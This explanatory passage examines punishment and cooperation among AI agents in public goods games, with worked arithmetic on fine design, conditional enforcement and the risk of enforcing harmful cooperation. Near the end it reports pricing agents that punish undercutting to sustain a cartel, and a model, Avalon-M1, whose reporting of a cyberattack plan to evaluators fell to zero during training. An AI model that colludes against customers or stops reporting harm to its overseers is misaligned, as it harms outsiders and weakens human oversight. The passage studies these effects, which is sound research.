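GPT-4o-mini contributed more than GPT-4o but earned almost 7 fewer tokens per round. GPT-4o lost almost nothing because it used rewards and hardly any punishment. Agents running o3-mini at its highest reasoning setting ended up with less than the 40 tokens they would have earned if nobody had contributed or punished. All the models rewarded more often than they punished, whereas people punished 1.66 times for every reward.

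Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that better reasoning does not by itself produce cooperation. They tested models available in early 2025, and the results for Avalon-M1 show that a newer reasoning model can cooperate almost fully when punishment is possible.

### Making enforcement cheaper

The simplest way to destroy less reward is to make fines no larger than deterrence requires. In the four-player game, a player gains 12 tokens by contributing nothing instead of all 20. Five punishment points take away 15 tokens, so if punishment is certain, further points destroy tokens without being needed for deterrence. The fining beam in Harvest, by contrast, destroys 51 points of reward per hit, however small the offence.

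A designer can also return fines to the group. If the tokens taken from targets in the frequent-punishment example were redistributed, the group would lose 5 tokens per round instead of 20, and its collective return would be 111 instead of 96. Paying the fines to the punisher would save just as much, but agents could then profit by punishing cooperators.

Enforcement can also respond to local conditions. In *Context-sensitive norm enforcement reduces sanctioning costs in spatial public goods games*, Lee, Cleveland and Szolnoki (2025) simulated players on a grid. Each player belonged to five overlapping groups of five and tended to copy more successful neighbours. Some players always imposed a fixed fine on defectors. Others doubled both the fine and their own cost of punishing in groups where at least half the members cooperated. In a second version, these players doubled the fine where fewer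 than half cooperated.

Suppose a punisher normally loses 0.4 points for each defector it punishes. In a group with four defectors, it loses 1.6 points under the first rule and 3.2 under the second. With one defector among four cooperators, it loses 0.8 under the first rule and 0.4 under the second. The first rule therefore takes less reward from a punisher who is outnumbered, and more where several cooperators can punish the same defector. Each defector that starts cooperating also makes the neighbouring groups more cooperative, which triggers stronger fines there.

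Defectors lost their dominance at a basic fine of 0.46 under the first rule and 0.54 under the second, a difference of 15%. This compares two conditional rules with each other, although Lee and colleagues describe it as a saving over uniform fines. It also covers only the basic fine, which punishers double in cooperative groups, so it is not a 15% cut in the total cost of punishment. Both rules failed when punishing cost more than about 0.7 points. The players copied each other instead of learning by reinforcement, so it is unknown whether trained agents would discover the better rule.

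An agent also loses less reward if it stops punishing targets that do not respond. Tang and colleagues take this approach in their adaptive method, and they warn that persistent punishment can harm the punisher.

### When cooperation itself does harm

Accurate punishment that uses few resources is still harmful if it enforces the wrong behaviour. Niranjani, Kumar and Tan (2026), in *Internal vs. External*, used an automated search to find rules for six language-model agents in a public goods game. The resulting rules were to contribute everything and punish anyone who did not. When the game multiplied contributions by 1.5, agents with these rules scored 0.470 on a combined measure of productivity, survival and harm, compared with 0.380 for agents that wrote their own rules by discussion and voting.

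The researchers then lowered the multiplier to 0.75, so every contribution destroyed value. The fixed rules still required full contributions and now scored worst, at 0.477 compared with 0.536. The agents that wrote their own rules could adapt them. In 30 runs across three games, they never proposed that agents pay to punish each other, although one of their rules set a 5% penalty for low contributions.

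Cooperation can also benefit the agents while harming people outside the group. When pricing algorithms punish a seller for undercutting, they help hold a cartel together. Suppose customers buy 10 − p units at price p, and each unit costs 2 to make. If the sellers raise the price from 2 to 6, they gain 16 in profit while their customers lose 24. A punishment that keeps the price at 6 and is rarely used would score very well on every measure above, because collective return counts only the sellers. A designer therefore has to include customers and other outsiders when judging whether a threat is worth preserving.

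Agents may also stop enforcing rules that protect outsiders. In one test of Avalon-M1, other agents pressed it to join a cyberattack. It never took part, but the share of runs in which an agent reported the plan to the evaluation team fell from 77% at training step 50 to zero by step 186 and stayed there. In another test, reports of an unsafe product fell and then largely recovered. Zarov and colleagues suggest that reporting declined because training never rewarded it, but they did not test this.
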